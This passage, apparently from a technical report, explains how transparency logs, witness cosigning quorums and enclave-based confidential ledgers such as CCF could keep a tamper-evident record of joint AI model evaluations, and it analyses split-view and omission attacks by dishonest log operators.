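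*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which is still a draft, proposes a larger change. Today an authority signs a certificate and collects promises that it will be logged. Under the draft, the authority would first add the certificate's contents to its own log, then have independent parties sign the state of that log, and then assemble a certificate containing an inclusion proof and those signatures. The main motive is to save space, because signatures that resist quantum computers are large. With ML-DSA-44, two promises and the authority's own signature would take 7,260 bytes per certificate. The new order would also replace the promise of a log entry with proof of one. The same order suits a joint evaluation, where no run should count until its entry is in the log.

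### The omission attack and the split view

A dishonest operator has two main ways to hide an entry. In an omission attack, it signs a promise to log a certificate but never adds the certificate to the tree. The victim's browser sees a valid promise, while the bank's monitor reads the whole log and doesn't find the certificate. The promise becomes evidence of misconduct if the operator cannot prove inclusion after the merge delay has passed. But the monitor never sees the promise, and the browser, which does, never requests the proof. Browser makers leave out this check to protect privacy, because requesting a proof for each certificate would reveal to the log's operator which websites the user visits.

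In a split view, the operator does add the entry, but only to the version of the log that it shows to some readers. Take the seven-entry evaluation log from the previous section, in which e1 and e2 record the start and the abort of run 1. The operator could keep two trees:

```
shown to the evaluator:  e0 e1 e2 e3 e4 e5 e6    roots R3, then R7
shown to the regulator:  e0 e3 e4 e5 e6          roots S3, then S5
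```

The evaluator, who saved R3, asks for a consistency proof to R7 and gets a valid one. The regulator, who saved S3, gets a valid proof to S5. Both trees are append-only, so neither reader's check can fail. A proof from S5 to R7 would fail, but nobody requests it because neither reader has both roots. A consistency proof compares a log with what the same reader saw earlier, and the operator has deceived the regulator from the start. *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that if readers talk only to the operator, it can always keep a separate log for each of them and maintain every log honestly.

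### Gossip between readers

The cure is for readers to compare checkpoints, which the field calls gossip. Doing so on the web is awkward because two browsers have no ordinary way to contact each other. Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs*, had websites carry the messages. In the simpler of their two protocols, each browser and each web server stores one checkpoint per log, the largest it has seen:

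1. The browser sends its checkpoint along with an ordinary encrypted request to a website.
2. The web server replies with its own, which may have come from an earlier visitor.
3. Each side compares the two. Checkpoints of equal size must have the same root, and a later checkpoint must not be smaller than an earlier one.
4. If the sizes differ, each side asks the log's operator for a consistency proof. If the proof is valid, they keep the larger checkpoint and discard the smaller.

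Discarding the smaller one loses nothing, because the larger log contains everything in it and would conflict with the same false histories.

If two of a log's checkpoints have the same size but different roots, anyone who receives the pair can stop trusting the log at once and pass the evidence on. A missing or invalid consistency proof justifies only a warning, and each recipient has to repeat the query before passing the warning on.

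The simple protocol puts considerable load on the logs. In the improved version, participants exchange two checkpoints and the consistency proof linking them, so the recipient often doesn't need to ask the operator. Chuat and colleagues simulated a year of web traffic in 112 countries, with one user in a thousand taking part. The improved version cut extra connections to the log from 8.58% of those users' encrypted web connections to 0.0058%. About 70% of participants held a checkpoint from the last 24 hours, compared with fewer than 22% of users who did not gossip and contacted the log only about certificates new to them. These figures describe how quickly checkpoints spread, not how often the protocol would catch an attack. The model of users' habits is based on one day of Swiss academic network traffic.

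Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip*, proposed moving this work from browsers and websites into the network. Routers would copy any checkpoint that passed through them unencrypted and forward the copy to a separate machine, the challenger. From time to time the challenger would ask the log to prove that the copied checkpoints were consistent with the current one, using a route that did not reveal which router it served. A log operator who couldn't tell the challengers apart would not know which history to show to which. For the same reason, an attacker must not be able to detect which routers make copies, so Dahlberg and colleagues measured whether copying slowed traffic down. On a programmable network card at 10 gigabits per second, throughput stayed the same as the share of copied traffic rose from zero to 100%. A Linux machine using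 a single processor core slowed down, and would have needed five cores to avoid this.

The proposal cannot protect a user if an attacker controls their whole connection. It also depends on browsers fetching checkpoints from logs without encryption. Browsers today don't fetch checkpoints at all, so a router would have very little to copy.

Gossip has worked better where readers already share a private channel. Fasllija's *Split-View Attack Protection for Transparency Systems* describes how Apple's Messages app puts hashes from Apple's log of users' encryption keys into the encrypted part of a small share of messages. The recipient's device then compares them with the hashes it received itself. The paper also describes a check that a reader can make alone, by requesting the checkpoint once under its own name and once anonymously, for instance through Tor. This would expose an operator that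 deceives only named readers. It would be weak protection for a log with three readers, because the operator could probably guess who was asking.

### A protocol with a proof

Meiklejohn and colleagues replaced conversations between readers with a fixed set of witnesses, independent services that check a log's checkpoints and vouch for them. The operator and the witnesses first spread a new checkpoint as follows:

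1. The operator sends it to all the witnesses.
2. Each witness that is online checks the signature and replies with the newest checkpoint it has stored for that log.
3. The operator sends a consistency proof from the stored checkpoint to the new one.
4. If the proof is valid, the witness stores the new checkpoint. If not, it can hand the material to an auditor.

A reader then asks the witnesses for their recent checkpoints, and each witness signs and returns those it has stored. The reader accepts the newest checkpoint that enough witnesses have returned.

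A counting argument shows how many witness signatures are enough. Suppose there are N witnesses, at most F of them dishonest, and the reader requires Q = (N + F + 1)/2 signatures on each checkpoint. Two accepted checkpoints then carry N + F + 1 signatures in total. Since there are only N witnesses, at least F + 1 of them must have signed both checkpoints, and at least one of those is honest. That witness has checked both checkpoints against a single history, so they cannot belong to different histories. For example, with four witnesses and at most one dishonest, Q is three, and any two groups of three share at least two witnesses.

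From this, Meiklejohn and colleagues prove that an operator cannot show one history to a reader and another to an honest mirror (a party that keeps a full copy of the log), provided that the reader and the mirror have used the same set of witnesses and that the hash function and signatures are secure. If several readers use the same witnesses as the mirror, the operator cannot show different histories to different readers either. The proof does not cover a set of witnesses that changes over time, which they leave to future research. The protocol also requires witnesses to be available. In the example with four, if the dishonest one does not respond, a reader cannot move to a new checkpoint unless the other three are all online.

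Their result is stronger than browser gossip's, because the reader refuses a checkpoint from a split history instead of learning about the split later. It also makes the protocol similar to cosigning, in which the log collects the witnesses' signatures in advance.

### Chrome's audits of promises

An omission attack can succeed even when everyone sees the same log, since that log may lack the promised certificate. To detect omissions, Chrome uploads a random selection of the promises and certificates it has encountered if the user has opted in, and a monitor at Google requests proofs of inclusion from the logs. If a promised certificate is still missing after the merge delay, Google knows that the log operator broke its promise.

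If participating browsers check each certificate with probability p, and an attacker shows them n false certificates, Treitz and Künnemann give the chance of detection as 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p were 1%, an attacker who showed one false certificate to each of a hundred such users would have a 63% chance of being detected, but one who showed it to a single user would have only a 1% chance. Random checks therefore deter mass attacks but do little to deter targeted ones. An evaluation log has so few entries that the parties could check every one.

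The audits reduce users' privacy somewhat, because each uploaded certificate names a website the user visited. Users also have to trust Google, which makes the browser, runs some of the logs and operates the only monitor that receives these uploads.

### Which designs can assign blame

Because Certificate Transparency does not prevent false certificates, its value lies in finding whoever was responsible for them. In September 2026 Treitz and Künnemann published an analysis of how far each design achieves this. They modelled the participants in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol and proves properties when no attack exists. They assumed that the cryptography is perfect and that any authority or log can be corrupt. A design provides accountability if its evidence always identifies the parties whose misconduct caused the harm and never implicates an innocent party.

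| Design | Who must be honest for readers to identify the source of a false certificate | Can readers blame an operator for hiding entries? |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency alone | The monitor and the logs | No |
| With audits of promises | The monitor | Yes |
| With gossip | The monitor and the logs | Yes |

Certificate Transparency alone fails when an authority and a log collude. The authority issues a false certificate, the log signs a promise but hides the entry, and an honest monitor reading the log finds nothing to report. In practice the attacker needs two corrupt trusted logs, because browsers require two promises. Audits fix this by sending the monitor the certificate from the victim's browser. The monitor can then use the authority's signature on the certificate to blame the authority without relying on the log, and use the promise to blame the log for the omission. The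 guarantee covers only certificates that somebody audits, and it assumes that the monitor knows which certificates are genuine and acts on what it finds.

Gossip gives the monitor less information. Suppose an operator shows a browser a log containing a certificate and shows the monitor a log without it. When the browser passes on its checkpoint, the monitor finds that the two histories are inconsistent and correctly blames the operator. But the checkpoint contains only a hash of the entries. Without the certificate itself, the monitor can't tell whether an authority issued a false one or the operator staged the conflict over a harmless one.

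This result is consistent with the 2020 proof that gossip defeats split views. Meiklejohn and colleagues prove that readers who follow their protocol end up with one history. They do not ask whether that history contains every certificate an operator promised to log, or who was at fault for a false one. Treitz and Künnemann agree that gossip exposes a split and proves the operator's guilt, and deny only that it identifies a guilty authority. They also modelled a weaker form of gossip, in which browsers send checkpoints to a single monitor. The 2020 theorem includes a mirror with a full copy of the log, which would have the entries that this monitor lacks.

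Treitz and Künnemann also sketch a remedy for a monitor that receives a false certificate and does nothing. The monitor would have to give each browser a signed receipt for what it had received, and a domain owner who later found the false certificate could use the receipt to show that the monitor had ignored it. With receipts, the model can assign blame even if authorities, logs and monitors are all corrupt. They present this as a demonstration, not a finished proposal.

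### Two rivals and an outside adjudicator

Gossip is much easier between a model owner and an evaluator than between millions of browsers. They know each other's identity, already have a way to communicate, and learn nothing from a checkpoint about an evaluation they are both taking part in. Each could send the other its latest signed checkpoint after every start, abort and completion. They should compare checkpoints before anyone receives a result, because an operator can maintain a split view until the next comparison. They should also fetch proofs over an authenticated connection. Treitz and Künnemann point out that a network attacker could otherwise replay an old answer and make an honest log appear dishonest.

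Swapping checkpoints would reveal whether the two rivals had been shown different versions of the log, but the 2026 analysis suggests that they should keep more than that. A root hash alone lets the evaluator show that the operator concealed something. Keeping the signed entry for the start of run 1 as well, with the enclave's measurement and boot-time key, lets it show which run disappeared.

None of this protects a regulator who reads the same log later. In the example above, the operator could show all seven entries to both rivals and the five-entry version to the regulator alone. The rivals' checkpoints would match, so they would have no reason to suspect anything, and the regulator's own consistency checks would also pass. To expose the split, somebody has to compare R7 with S5. The regulator can do this by demanding a checkpoint directly from each rival before it accepts a result, and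 only one rival needs to be honest.

But the model owner and the evaluator may both prefer the shorter history. The owner wants a clean pass, and an evaluator that the owner pays may not want to disclose an abort. If both withhold R7, or send S5 instead, the regulator has nothing to compare. It would need a checkpoint from someone whom neither of them controls and who was already watching the log when the abort happened.

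## Witnesses that cosign the state of a log

An independent witness can supply the checkpoint that the regulator lacks. A witness is a service that stores the last checkpoint it signed for a log and signs a new one only if the new log extends the old one. Suppose an honest witness had signed R3, which covers the abort of run 1. The operator could then never get the witness's signature on the five-entry history without the abort. A regulator who required that signature would reject the shorter history even if both rivals vouched for it.

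Gossip exposes a split view only after readers have accepted a checkpoint. The operator has to collect witnesses' signatures, called cosignatures, before readers accept the checkpoint, and readers can verify them offline.

In *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) proposed witness cosigning for any authority whose signature many people rely on, including logs, time servers and software publishers. They objected to checking after the fact because an attacker can install malware that disables the check before it runs. An attacker who controls the victim's internet connection can also block the check permanently. A regulator that gets all its evidence from the host is in a similar position to that victim. If the regulator demands cosignatures, a dishonest host has to corrupt enough witnesses or show the false statement to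 an honest one.

CoSi, the protocol by Syta and colleagues, merges the cosignatures into one signature of under 100 bytes when nearly all witnesses take part. In a test with simulated network delays, it collected cosignatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds. A log with ten witnesses doesn't need this compression and can list the signatures one after another, as current systems do. Syta and colleagues also wanted witnesses to publish what they signed and check it where possible, even by rebuilding software from its source. Today's witnesses do much less, so they need few resources and can work without seeing any entries.

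### How a witness signs a checkpoint

The current protocol comes from C2SP, a project in which developers maintain shared cryptographic specifications. According to its *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, an exchange goes like this:

1. The log sends the witness an old size, a consistency proof and a new checkpoint. The old size should be that of the last checkpoint this witness cosigned.
2. The witness looks up the log by its origin line and checks the log's signature.
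3. It compares the old size with the one it has stored.
4. It verifies the consistency proof from its stored root to the new one.
5. It saves the new checkpoint.
6. It returns a cosignature that includes the current time.

If the witness last signed R3 and the log now has seven entries, the request looks like this:

```
old 3
[L2]
[L3]
[N01]
[N46]

evals.example/joint-log
7
[R7]

— evals.example/joint-log [signature]
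```

The four hashes are the proof from size 3 to size 7 that the evaluator checked earlier. The witness needs to store only one checkpoint per log, however long the log grows.

If a check fails, the witness replies with one of the web's standard error codes:

| Code | Reason for refusing |
|---|---|
| 404 | The witness does not know this log |
| 403 | No signature on the checkpoint comes from a key it trusts for this log |
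| 400 | The old size is larger than the new one |
| 409 | The old size differs from the stored one, or the two sizes are equal but the roots differ |
| 422 | The consistency proof is wrong |

An operator that had rewritten e2 would get a 422. The witness may keep the request, since a properly signed checkpoint with a failed proof could be evidence of cheating. A 409 often has an innocent cause, such as an operator losing track of what the witness last signed. The witness returns the stored size with the refusal, and the operator can try again.

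The witness has to compare the sizes and save the new checkpoint in one atomic step. Otherwise, when two requests arrive together, an older size can overwrite a newer one. Suppose the witness has stored size 3, and the log submits checkpoints of size 5 and size 7 at the same moment. Both pass because both are valid extensions of size 3. The witness saves size 7 and cosigns it, then finishes the other request and overwrites its record with size 5. The operator can now replace e5 and e6, which record the completion of run 2 and the release of its result, and get the same witness to cosign a different seven-entry log. The witness must also save the checkpoint before it replies, because a crash between replying and saving would leave it with no record of a cosignature it had already issued.

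### What a cosignature establishes

Niels Möller, who works on Sigsum, pointed out on the project's mailing list that a reader with only one cosignature from a witness has to assume it is the witness's first for that log. A witness that has never seen a log accepts whatever tree it gets, because it has nothing to compare it with. But two cosignatures by the same honest witness prove that the larger tree still contains everything in the smaller one. The parties to an evaluation should therefore have the witnesses sign a checkpoint before they register the plan.

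In a later message, Möller wrote that a witness makes three claims when it cosigns: it has seen this tree published by this log, the tree is the latest it has seen as of the stated time, and the tree includes every entry it has ever cosigned for that log. C2SP's *Transparency Log Cosignatures* defines cosignatures in much the same way. A cosigner may also announce that its signature means more, such as that it has copied the whole log. An institute that kept such a copy of an evaluation log could show which entry had disappeared.

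An ordinary witness never reads the entries. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of a firmware log, where a witness cannot tell whether the firmware is legitimate. Cosignatures on an evaluation log therefore do not show whether entries are false or runs are missing. They also do not show that any optional lines an operator adds below the root hash are true, such as a line reading "runs so far: 1".

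A witness would also cosign a second log from the same host, so the host could record its failures in one log and its successes in another, with both logs append-only and validly cosigned. To prevent this, the parties have to agree on the log's name and key beforehand, and anyone who later relies on a result has to check that it comes from that log.

Witnesses see only hashes, so an outsider can serve as one without learning the model's name or the questions. The outsider does learn the log's name and when the log grows. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a witness that publishes statistics, including the observed size of each log. If a log served a single evaluation, anyone could use those statistics to count the evaluation's events.

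Witnesses can misbehave too, and misuse of a witness's key is harder to detect than misuse of a log's key. Transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* explains that witnesses keep no history of what they signed, so nobody can compare a suspicious cosignature with a full record. It describes a prototype that runs the witness in protected memory on Google's cloud, with the key in Google's key store and public records of which software may use it. Readers then have to trust the witness's operator less but Google and the chip maker AMD more, so the design would be poorly suited to an evaluator testing a Google model.

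### How many cosignatures are enough

Möller noted that if a reader and a monitor trust entirely separate witnesses, the log can show them different trees without anyone noticing, even if both require cosignatures. To prevent this, their sets of witnesses must share at least one honest member.

The counting argument by which Meiklejohn and colleagues set their threshold extends to readers and monitors with different requirements. Suppose there are n witnesses, of which f are dishonest, and that a reader accepts a checkpoint with k cosignatures while a monitor requires m. At least k + m − n witnesses must then have signed both checkpoints. One of them is certain to be honest if that number is larger than f, so the condition is:

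```
k + m > n + f
```

In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda gives the example of readers who accept any 3 cosignatures out of 10 and monitors who require 8. If no witnesses are dishonest, 8 is the minimum for monitors, because 3 and 8 add up to 11 and at least one of the ten witnesses must therefore have signed both the reader's checkpoint and the monitor's. If monitors accepted 7, the log could show one history to the reader's three witnesses and another to the remaining seven.

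If one witness is dishonest, m = 8 is no longer enough, because that witness could sign both histories, joined by two honest witnesses for the reader and the other seven for the monitor. Raising m to 9 fixes this, because at least two witnesses must then sign both histories and only one of them can be dishonest. With two dishonest witnesses, monitors need all ten cosignatures, and either dishonest witness can block them by withholding its own. Three dishonest witnesses can satisfy a reader by themselves, so no value of m helps.

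An operator that has already used three honest witnesses to deceive a reader cannot collect eight cosignatures on the version it shows the monitor. The monitor may therefore see only that cosignatures are missing, rather than two conflicting checkpoints. It must treat missing cosignatures as a possible attack, although three witnesses with broken servers would also cause this.

Operators often run several copies of a witness so that it stays available if one fails. But if two copies do not share their records, a log could show them different histories, and both would sign without detecting the conflict. Valsorda therefore says that when readers accept a cosignature from any copy, monitors need all the cosignatures from at least eight operators.

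Meiklejohn and colleagues had readers and the mirror follow the same rule, so k equals m. That is the simplest choice for an evaluation log with only a few readers. Operators of public logs prefer a small k because readers' software then keeps working when many witnesses are offline. But they have to deliver the extra cosignatures to monitors, and *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* does not specify how. Some logs could collect them in the background. For others, the witnesses might have to deal with monitors directly, and the developers are still discussing how.

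### Refusing an old checkpoint

Cosignatures make it harder for an operator to redate R3 and present it as current, because each witness adds the time from its own clock. If the regulator accepts only cosignatures from the last ten minutes, the operator has to ask the witnesses to cosign R3 again. Any honest witness that has signed R7 will refuse, because its stored size is now 7.

A witness that has not yet seen R7 would still sign R3, but the quorum condition covers this case too. Once someone has accepted R7 with k cosignatures, the operator can no longer collect m fresh ones on R3, because at least one honest witness would have to sign R3 after signing R7. The operator can still stop the log for everyone by withholding the last four entries from all the witnesses, who will then go on signing R3 with the correct time.

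When no new entries arrive, the log sends the witnesses the same checkpoint to sign again. Valsorda's keyserver, which publishes encryption keys by email address, does this once a day. The first version of its monitoring tool did not check the times, and he notes that 15 more lines of code fix this. As with the merge delay, a day is too long for evaluations. Renewing every five minutes would send each witness 288 requests a day, well below the 1,440 a day that he registered for the keyserver.

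### The witnesses that exist

Google's TrustFabric team has built the ArmoredWitness, a small dedicated device that protects the signing key in custom hardware. Transparency.dev says custodians around the world hold 15 of them, but it describes TrustFabric as the single "reputational unit" behind them. In the quorum rule, n should be the number of organisations that could cheat independently, so the 15 devices should count as one witness. If a Google model were being tested, that witness would belong to the company under test.

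Log operators can find other witnesses through the Witness Network, which keeps public lists of logs whose operators want cosignatures. Participating witnesses load these lists automatically, so operators don't have to approach each witness. Valsorda got his log onto the testing list by submitting three lines of text, and several witnesses then accepted it.

Many of these services are not yet ready to be relied on in disputes between companies. IPng Networks has a testing witness and a staging witness for trials under realistic conditions. IPng has load-tested the staging witness at 600 requests a second with 50,000 logs, so capacity is not the problem. But it runs both witnesses on a best-effort basis, and in the second half of 2026 its production witness still had no launch date. Google lists development and staging witnesses and is still preparing one for production. Geomys, which Valsorda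 runs, has a staging witness that uses ordinary software keys and does not alert anyone by phone when it goes down.

*Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes Sigsum's first standard policy for production use, which has two logs and three witnesses. Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis run one witness each, but all three companies have the same parent company. Rudberg calls this a weakness and expects later policies to add more independent witnesses.

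Valsorda's demonstration has a similar problem. Its readers accept two cosignatures from three witnesses, run by TrustFabric, Mullvad and Geomys. Geomys also runs the keyserver. If Geomys were dishonest, it could sign one history with TrustFabric and another with Mullvad. The setup fails the quorum condition because two plus two does not exceed three plus one.

Cosigning adds little delay. Valsorda's log contacts its three witnesses at the same time and waits less than a second for enough replies. In simulations by Meiklejohn and colleagues, a checkpoint reached enough witnesses in 0.3 to 0.5 seconds when most were honest and reachable. It took about three seconds when a quarter of them were hostile and the rest were online 90% of the time. A log could therefore wait for cosignatures after every start, abort and completion without noticeably slowing an evaluation that takes minutes or hours.

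### Choosing witnesses for two rivals

The model owner and the evaluator are good candidates for witnesses because each trusts itself. If every valid checkpoint needs both of their cosignatures, nobody can persuade a regulator to accept a history that conflicts with what either has already signed. But the two could collude, so at least one witness must be a third party.

A party whose cosignature is required can also halt the log by withholding it. In a joint evaluation, this would give that party nearly the same special privilege as the host. If the result cannot leave the enclave until the log has confirmed it, an owner who expects a bad score could block the result by taking its witness offline and reporting a fault.

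The table shows the trade-off when all readers, including monitors, require the same number of cosignatures:

| Witnesses | Cosignatures required | Dishonest witnesses who still cannot split the log | Absent witnesses who still cannot halt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

A simple majority of five witnesses cannot reliably prevent a split log if even one witness is dishonest. If the witnesses are the two rivals and three outsiders, and four of the five must cosign, the rivals cannot split the log even if they collude, and neither can halt it alone. They can still halt it together, or one of them can halt it while an outsider is offline. With five outsiders and a threshold of five out of seven, the two rivals together can neither split nor halt the log, provided that all five outsiders are online.

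That condition is hard to meet for services that run on a best-effort basis, but adding witnesses relaxes it. In the model of Meiklejohn and colleagues, the share of witnesses online must be at least (Q + F)/N, where Q is the number of cosignatures required, F the number of dishonest witnesses and N the total number of witnesses. With seven witnesses, two of them dishonest, 100% must be online. With thirteen witnesses, two of them dishonest, Q is 8 and the required share falls to 77%. But the six extra witnesses must be independent organisations, and there may not yet be that many willing to promise a reliable service.

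Neutral institutes would be natural choices for outside witnesses. A government AI institute, a university and a standards body could each run a witness at little cost, and evaluators could witness the logs of tests in which they play no part. An institute should not count as neutral in a test where it is the evaluator, and neither should a laboratory that depends on the model owner for funding or computing.

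Public witnesses sign for thousands of logs automatically and need not know that one of them concerns AI, so they have little reason to favour either side and are hard to lobby. But they have no obligation to the parties, and an operator can withdraw a staging witness or replace its key in the middle of an evaluation. It therefore seems best to combine public witnesses with institutes that have promised to stay online. The group cannot be open to everyone because, as Syta and colleagues warn, an attacker could then join under many names and fill the quorum with its own witnesses.

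Rival states would find this harder, because each may suspect the other of influencing supposedly neutral institutes. Syta and colleagues suggest grouping witnesses by geopolitical region and requiring agreement from a minimum number of witnesses in each region and a minimum number of regions. A region then can't gain influence by setting up more servers. But the quorum condition applies to regions too. If any two of three regions suffice, a dishonest region can sign one history with the second region and a conflicting history with the third. If every region has to agree, a state is safe as long as its own witnesses are honest, but any state can halt the log. Two states that trust nobody else would probably have to accept this veto.

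An agreement can at least make the veto less useful. Syta and colleagues consider a manufacturer whose witnesses try to extort it by refusing to sign software updates. If users can install an update by hand with few or no cosignatures, the threat loses most of its force. The parties to an evaluation could agree that after an hour without one side's cosignature, the log may continue with the others' cosignatures. The checkpoint would show that a signature was missing, and the absent side would have to explain why. Until that side returned, readers would have weaker protection against a split view, so the exception should cover recording the interruption but not releasing a result.

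Who runs the log matters less when there are enough independent witnesses. An Internet-Draft by Mih (2026) describes a log in which the party that writes the entries also keeps them, while outside witnesses verify the log's checkpoints and can countersign them. A host that kept an evaluation log this way could not rewrite it unnoticed. But the host could still read every entry stored in plain text and refuse to add the evaluator's complaint about an abort.

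## Confidential ledgers that run inside enclaves

A log's operator can read entries and refuse new ones because its own software handles them. A confidential ledger runs that software in enclaves. The operator still owns the machines and disks, but it can't look inside the code that accepts, orders, encrypts and signs the entries, or change that code unnoticed.

Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is open-source software for building ledgers that run inside enclaves. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder et al., 2023) separates three roles: operators supply the machines, called nodes; members of a consortium set the rules, including which code the nodes may run; and users submit and read entries. In a joint evaluation, a cloud company could be the operator, and the model owner, the evaluator and a neutral institute could be the members. The enclave that runs the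 test would be a user.

Howard and colleagues do not trust the operators, the users or the machines' operating systems. They also do not trust any single member, provided that the consortium has several independent members and suitable voting rules. They trust the chip and its manufacturer, and they assume that the code inside the enclaves is correct and that operators will not deliberately make the service unavailable. The last assumption is a problem for an evaluation, because a host that ran every node could switch off the ledger along with the test. But CCF allows several operators, so the three members could each run one node, and any two nodes would keep the ledger running.

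### How an entry gets into the ledger

Suppose three nodes keep the evaluation log from the earlier sections, and the evaluator submits e2, the record that run 1 closed without completing.

1. The evaluator's software connects to a node, checks its attestation and sends the entry over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
2. One node, the primary, carries out every write. If the evaluator has reached one of the other two, called backups, that node forwards the request.
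3. The primary checks that the evaluator may write to the ledger, runs the application's code and appends the result to its own copy. It replies with a transaction ID such as 2.15. The 15 is the entry's position (votes and signatures take up positions too), and the 2 is the number of the current view, the period in which this node is the primary.
4. The primary sends the entry to the backups. Each backup appends it only if the ID of the preceding entry matches its own copy.
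5. At intervals, the primary signs the Merkle root of the whole ledger and appends the signature as a separate entry.
6. Once a majority of nodes, here two of three, holds that signature, the primary treats it and everything before it as committed.
7. The evaluator asks whether 2.15 has committed and requests a receipt.

The reply in step 3 does not guarantee that the ledger will keep e2. If the primary crashes before step 6, the nodes elect a new one, which may never have received e2 or may discard it because no signature followed it. The evaluator would then see the status "invalid" and have to submit e2 again. If an enclave released a score after only the reply in step 3, the ledger might have no record of the run.

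A ledger with n nodes survives the crash of up to (n − 1)/2 of them, rounded down, but this guarantee doesn't cover nodes that send false messages. Protocols that tolerate such nodes often need two-thirds of the nodes to follow the protocol, which Howard and colleagues call unrealistic in a cloud where the parties don't all run their own nodes. CCF instead relies on the hardware, which should prevent a node from sending false messages once the other nodes have verified its code, whoever owns the machine.

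Encryption also makes it harder for an operator to suppress the evaluator's complaint about an abort, because the operator can't identify the complaint by its contents. The operator could still block every connection from the evaluator. The evaluator could then try another node, but this helps only if a different organisation runs that node.

### What a receipt proves

A receipt is a signed inclusion proof that anyone can check offline. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *CCF Profile for COSE Receipts*, define the entry's leaf hash like this:

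```
leaf = H( hash of the full ledger entry
          || H(commit evidence)
          || hash of the submitted data )
```

The first part covers internal details that an auditor of the ledger software may need. The third lets a regulator confirm that the receipt belongs to e2. The commit evidence is a secret string that a valid receipt must contain, and the enclave reveals it only after the entry has committed. The primary writes its signatures to disk before a majority has confirmed them, so without this string an operator reading the disk could assemble a receipt for an entry that the ledger later discarded. Microsoft's *Azure confidential ledger write transaction receipts* explains that the ledger derives the string from the transaction ID and its own secret keys.

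CCF's tree has no prefix bytes to distinguish entries from nodes, and it doesn't need them because the input to a leaf hash is always 96 bytes long and the input to a node hash is always 64. A more important difference from the logs described earlier is that the profile defines inclusion proofs but no consistency proofs. A reader therefore has to trust the enclaves or audit the ledger to be sure that it dropped nothing between two receipts.

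### Private and public entries

CCF applications keep their data in named tables that are either private or public. The enclave encrypts changes to private tables with a key called the ledger secret before writing them to disk. It writes changes to public tables in plain text, so anyone can audit them from a copy of the files alone. Tables are private unless the developer makes them public, but CCF's own records of nodes, members and votes are always public.

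An evaluation ledger could make the hash of the plan and the start and end of each run public, and keep the reason for an abort private. The operator stores the files, so it can still see when an encrypted private entry arrived and roughly how long it is.

Unlike an ordinary log, the ledger can also compute on secret entries. Howard and colleagues give the example of a ledger shared by banks, in which only a financial regulator may ask for the names of customers whose total funds exceed some threshold. An evaluation ledger could let a regulator see only how many runs had started under a plan. Because the regulator couldn't see the entries, it would have to trust the ledger's code to count correctly.

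### How members vote on new code

Whoever can replace the code can undo all these protections. CCF controls replacement through a constitution, a JavaScript program the members agree on before launch. The constitution lists the changes members can propose and the votes each change needs. To approve new software, a member proposes adding the software's measurement to the list of permitted measurements, and the others submit signed ballots. If the proposal passes, a node running that software can join and receive the ledger's keys.

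The ledger records every proposal and ballot in plain text. Microsoft's *Proposing and Voting for a Proposal* describes a case in which one of three members proposes adding a fourth. The proposal passes by two votes to one, and the vote against stays on record. Each ballot is a small program that can examine the proposal, so an evaluator could submit one that approves an update only if its measurement matches that of the evaluator's own build.

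The default constitution requires more than half of the members to agree. Microsoft's *Governance* also describes a version with vetoes and one with an "operating member", who may change the code and the nodes alone. The choice makes a big difference to two rivals:

| Members | Rule | Who can bring in new code |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and evaluator | Strict majority | Only both together |
| Owner, evaluator and institute | Strict majority | Any two of the three |
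| Owner, evaluator and institute | Strict majority with veto | Any two, if the third does not veto |
| Owner, evaluator and institute | Owner is the operating member | The owner alone |

In the second row, the owner and the institute could outvote the evaluator and install code that publishes the evaluator's private entries. The evaluator would see the vote in the ledger and could stop submitting, but it could not withdraw earlier entries. Each rival should therefore have a veto over new code and changes to the constitution, which members can otherwise amend by an ordinary vote. A constitution can set a different threshold for each action, so a simple majority could still decide routine matters such as replacing a failed node.

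A veto can also block an urgent security patch. The ledger would keep recording entries with the old code, but the parties would have to decide whether they still trusted it.

### Recovering from a disaster

If most of the nodes fail at once, the rest cannot commit anything, and the operator has to start a new service from the ledger files on disk. The new service can read the public tables immediately, but to read the private ones it needs the ledger secret, which the failed nodes kept in their enclaves' memory.

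To allow recovery after a disaster, CCF also stores an encrypted copy of the ledger secret in the ledger. It splits the key to that copy into n recovery shares and encrypts each share for one member. Any k shares can rebuild the key, but fewer than k reveal nothing about the ledger secret. During recovery, members submit their shares to the new enclaves, which rebuild the key and decrypt the private tables.

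The number k also determines who can read the ledger without an enclave. Any k members could privately pool their shares and decrypt every private entry in a copy of the files. With three members and k = 2, the owner and the institute could do this without the evaluator. With k = 3 they could not, but one member who lost its key, or refused to cooperate after a disaster, could make the private records permanently unreadable. If the only members are two rivals, k = 1 would let either of them read everything alone, while k = 2 would carry the same risk of permanent loss.

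A recovery may also lose recent entries, including committed ones, because the surviving files may be incomplete. The new service gets a new identity certificate, so users can tell that a recovery took place. Birkholz and colleagues warn in their CCF profile that a malicious operator could exploit the recovery process by starting the new service from an old copy of the files, such as one made before e2. Before the members vote on whether to open a recovered service, they should check that it contains the entries for which they hold the latest receipts.

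### How fast it is

Howard and colleagues tested CCF on 16-core virtual machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, using Intel's SGX enclaves. Clients posted and read private messages of 20 characters. These are their 2023 results for a service with five nodes, in requests per second:

| Application language | Writes in enclaves | Writes without enclaves | Reads in enclaves | Reads without enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
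| C++ | 64,800 | 118,000 | 881,000 | 1,240,000 |
| JavaScript | 15,700 | 33,700 | 90,700 | 219,000 |

SGX reduced the C++ version's write speed by about 45%. Howard and colleagues expected newer hardware to have less overhead, and cited early tests of AMD's SEV-SNP showing an overhead of 2–8%.

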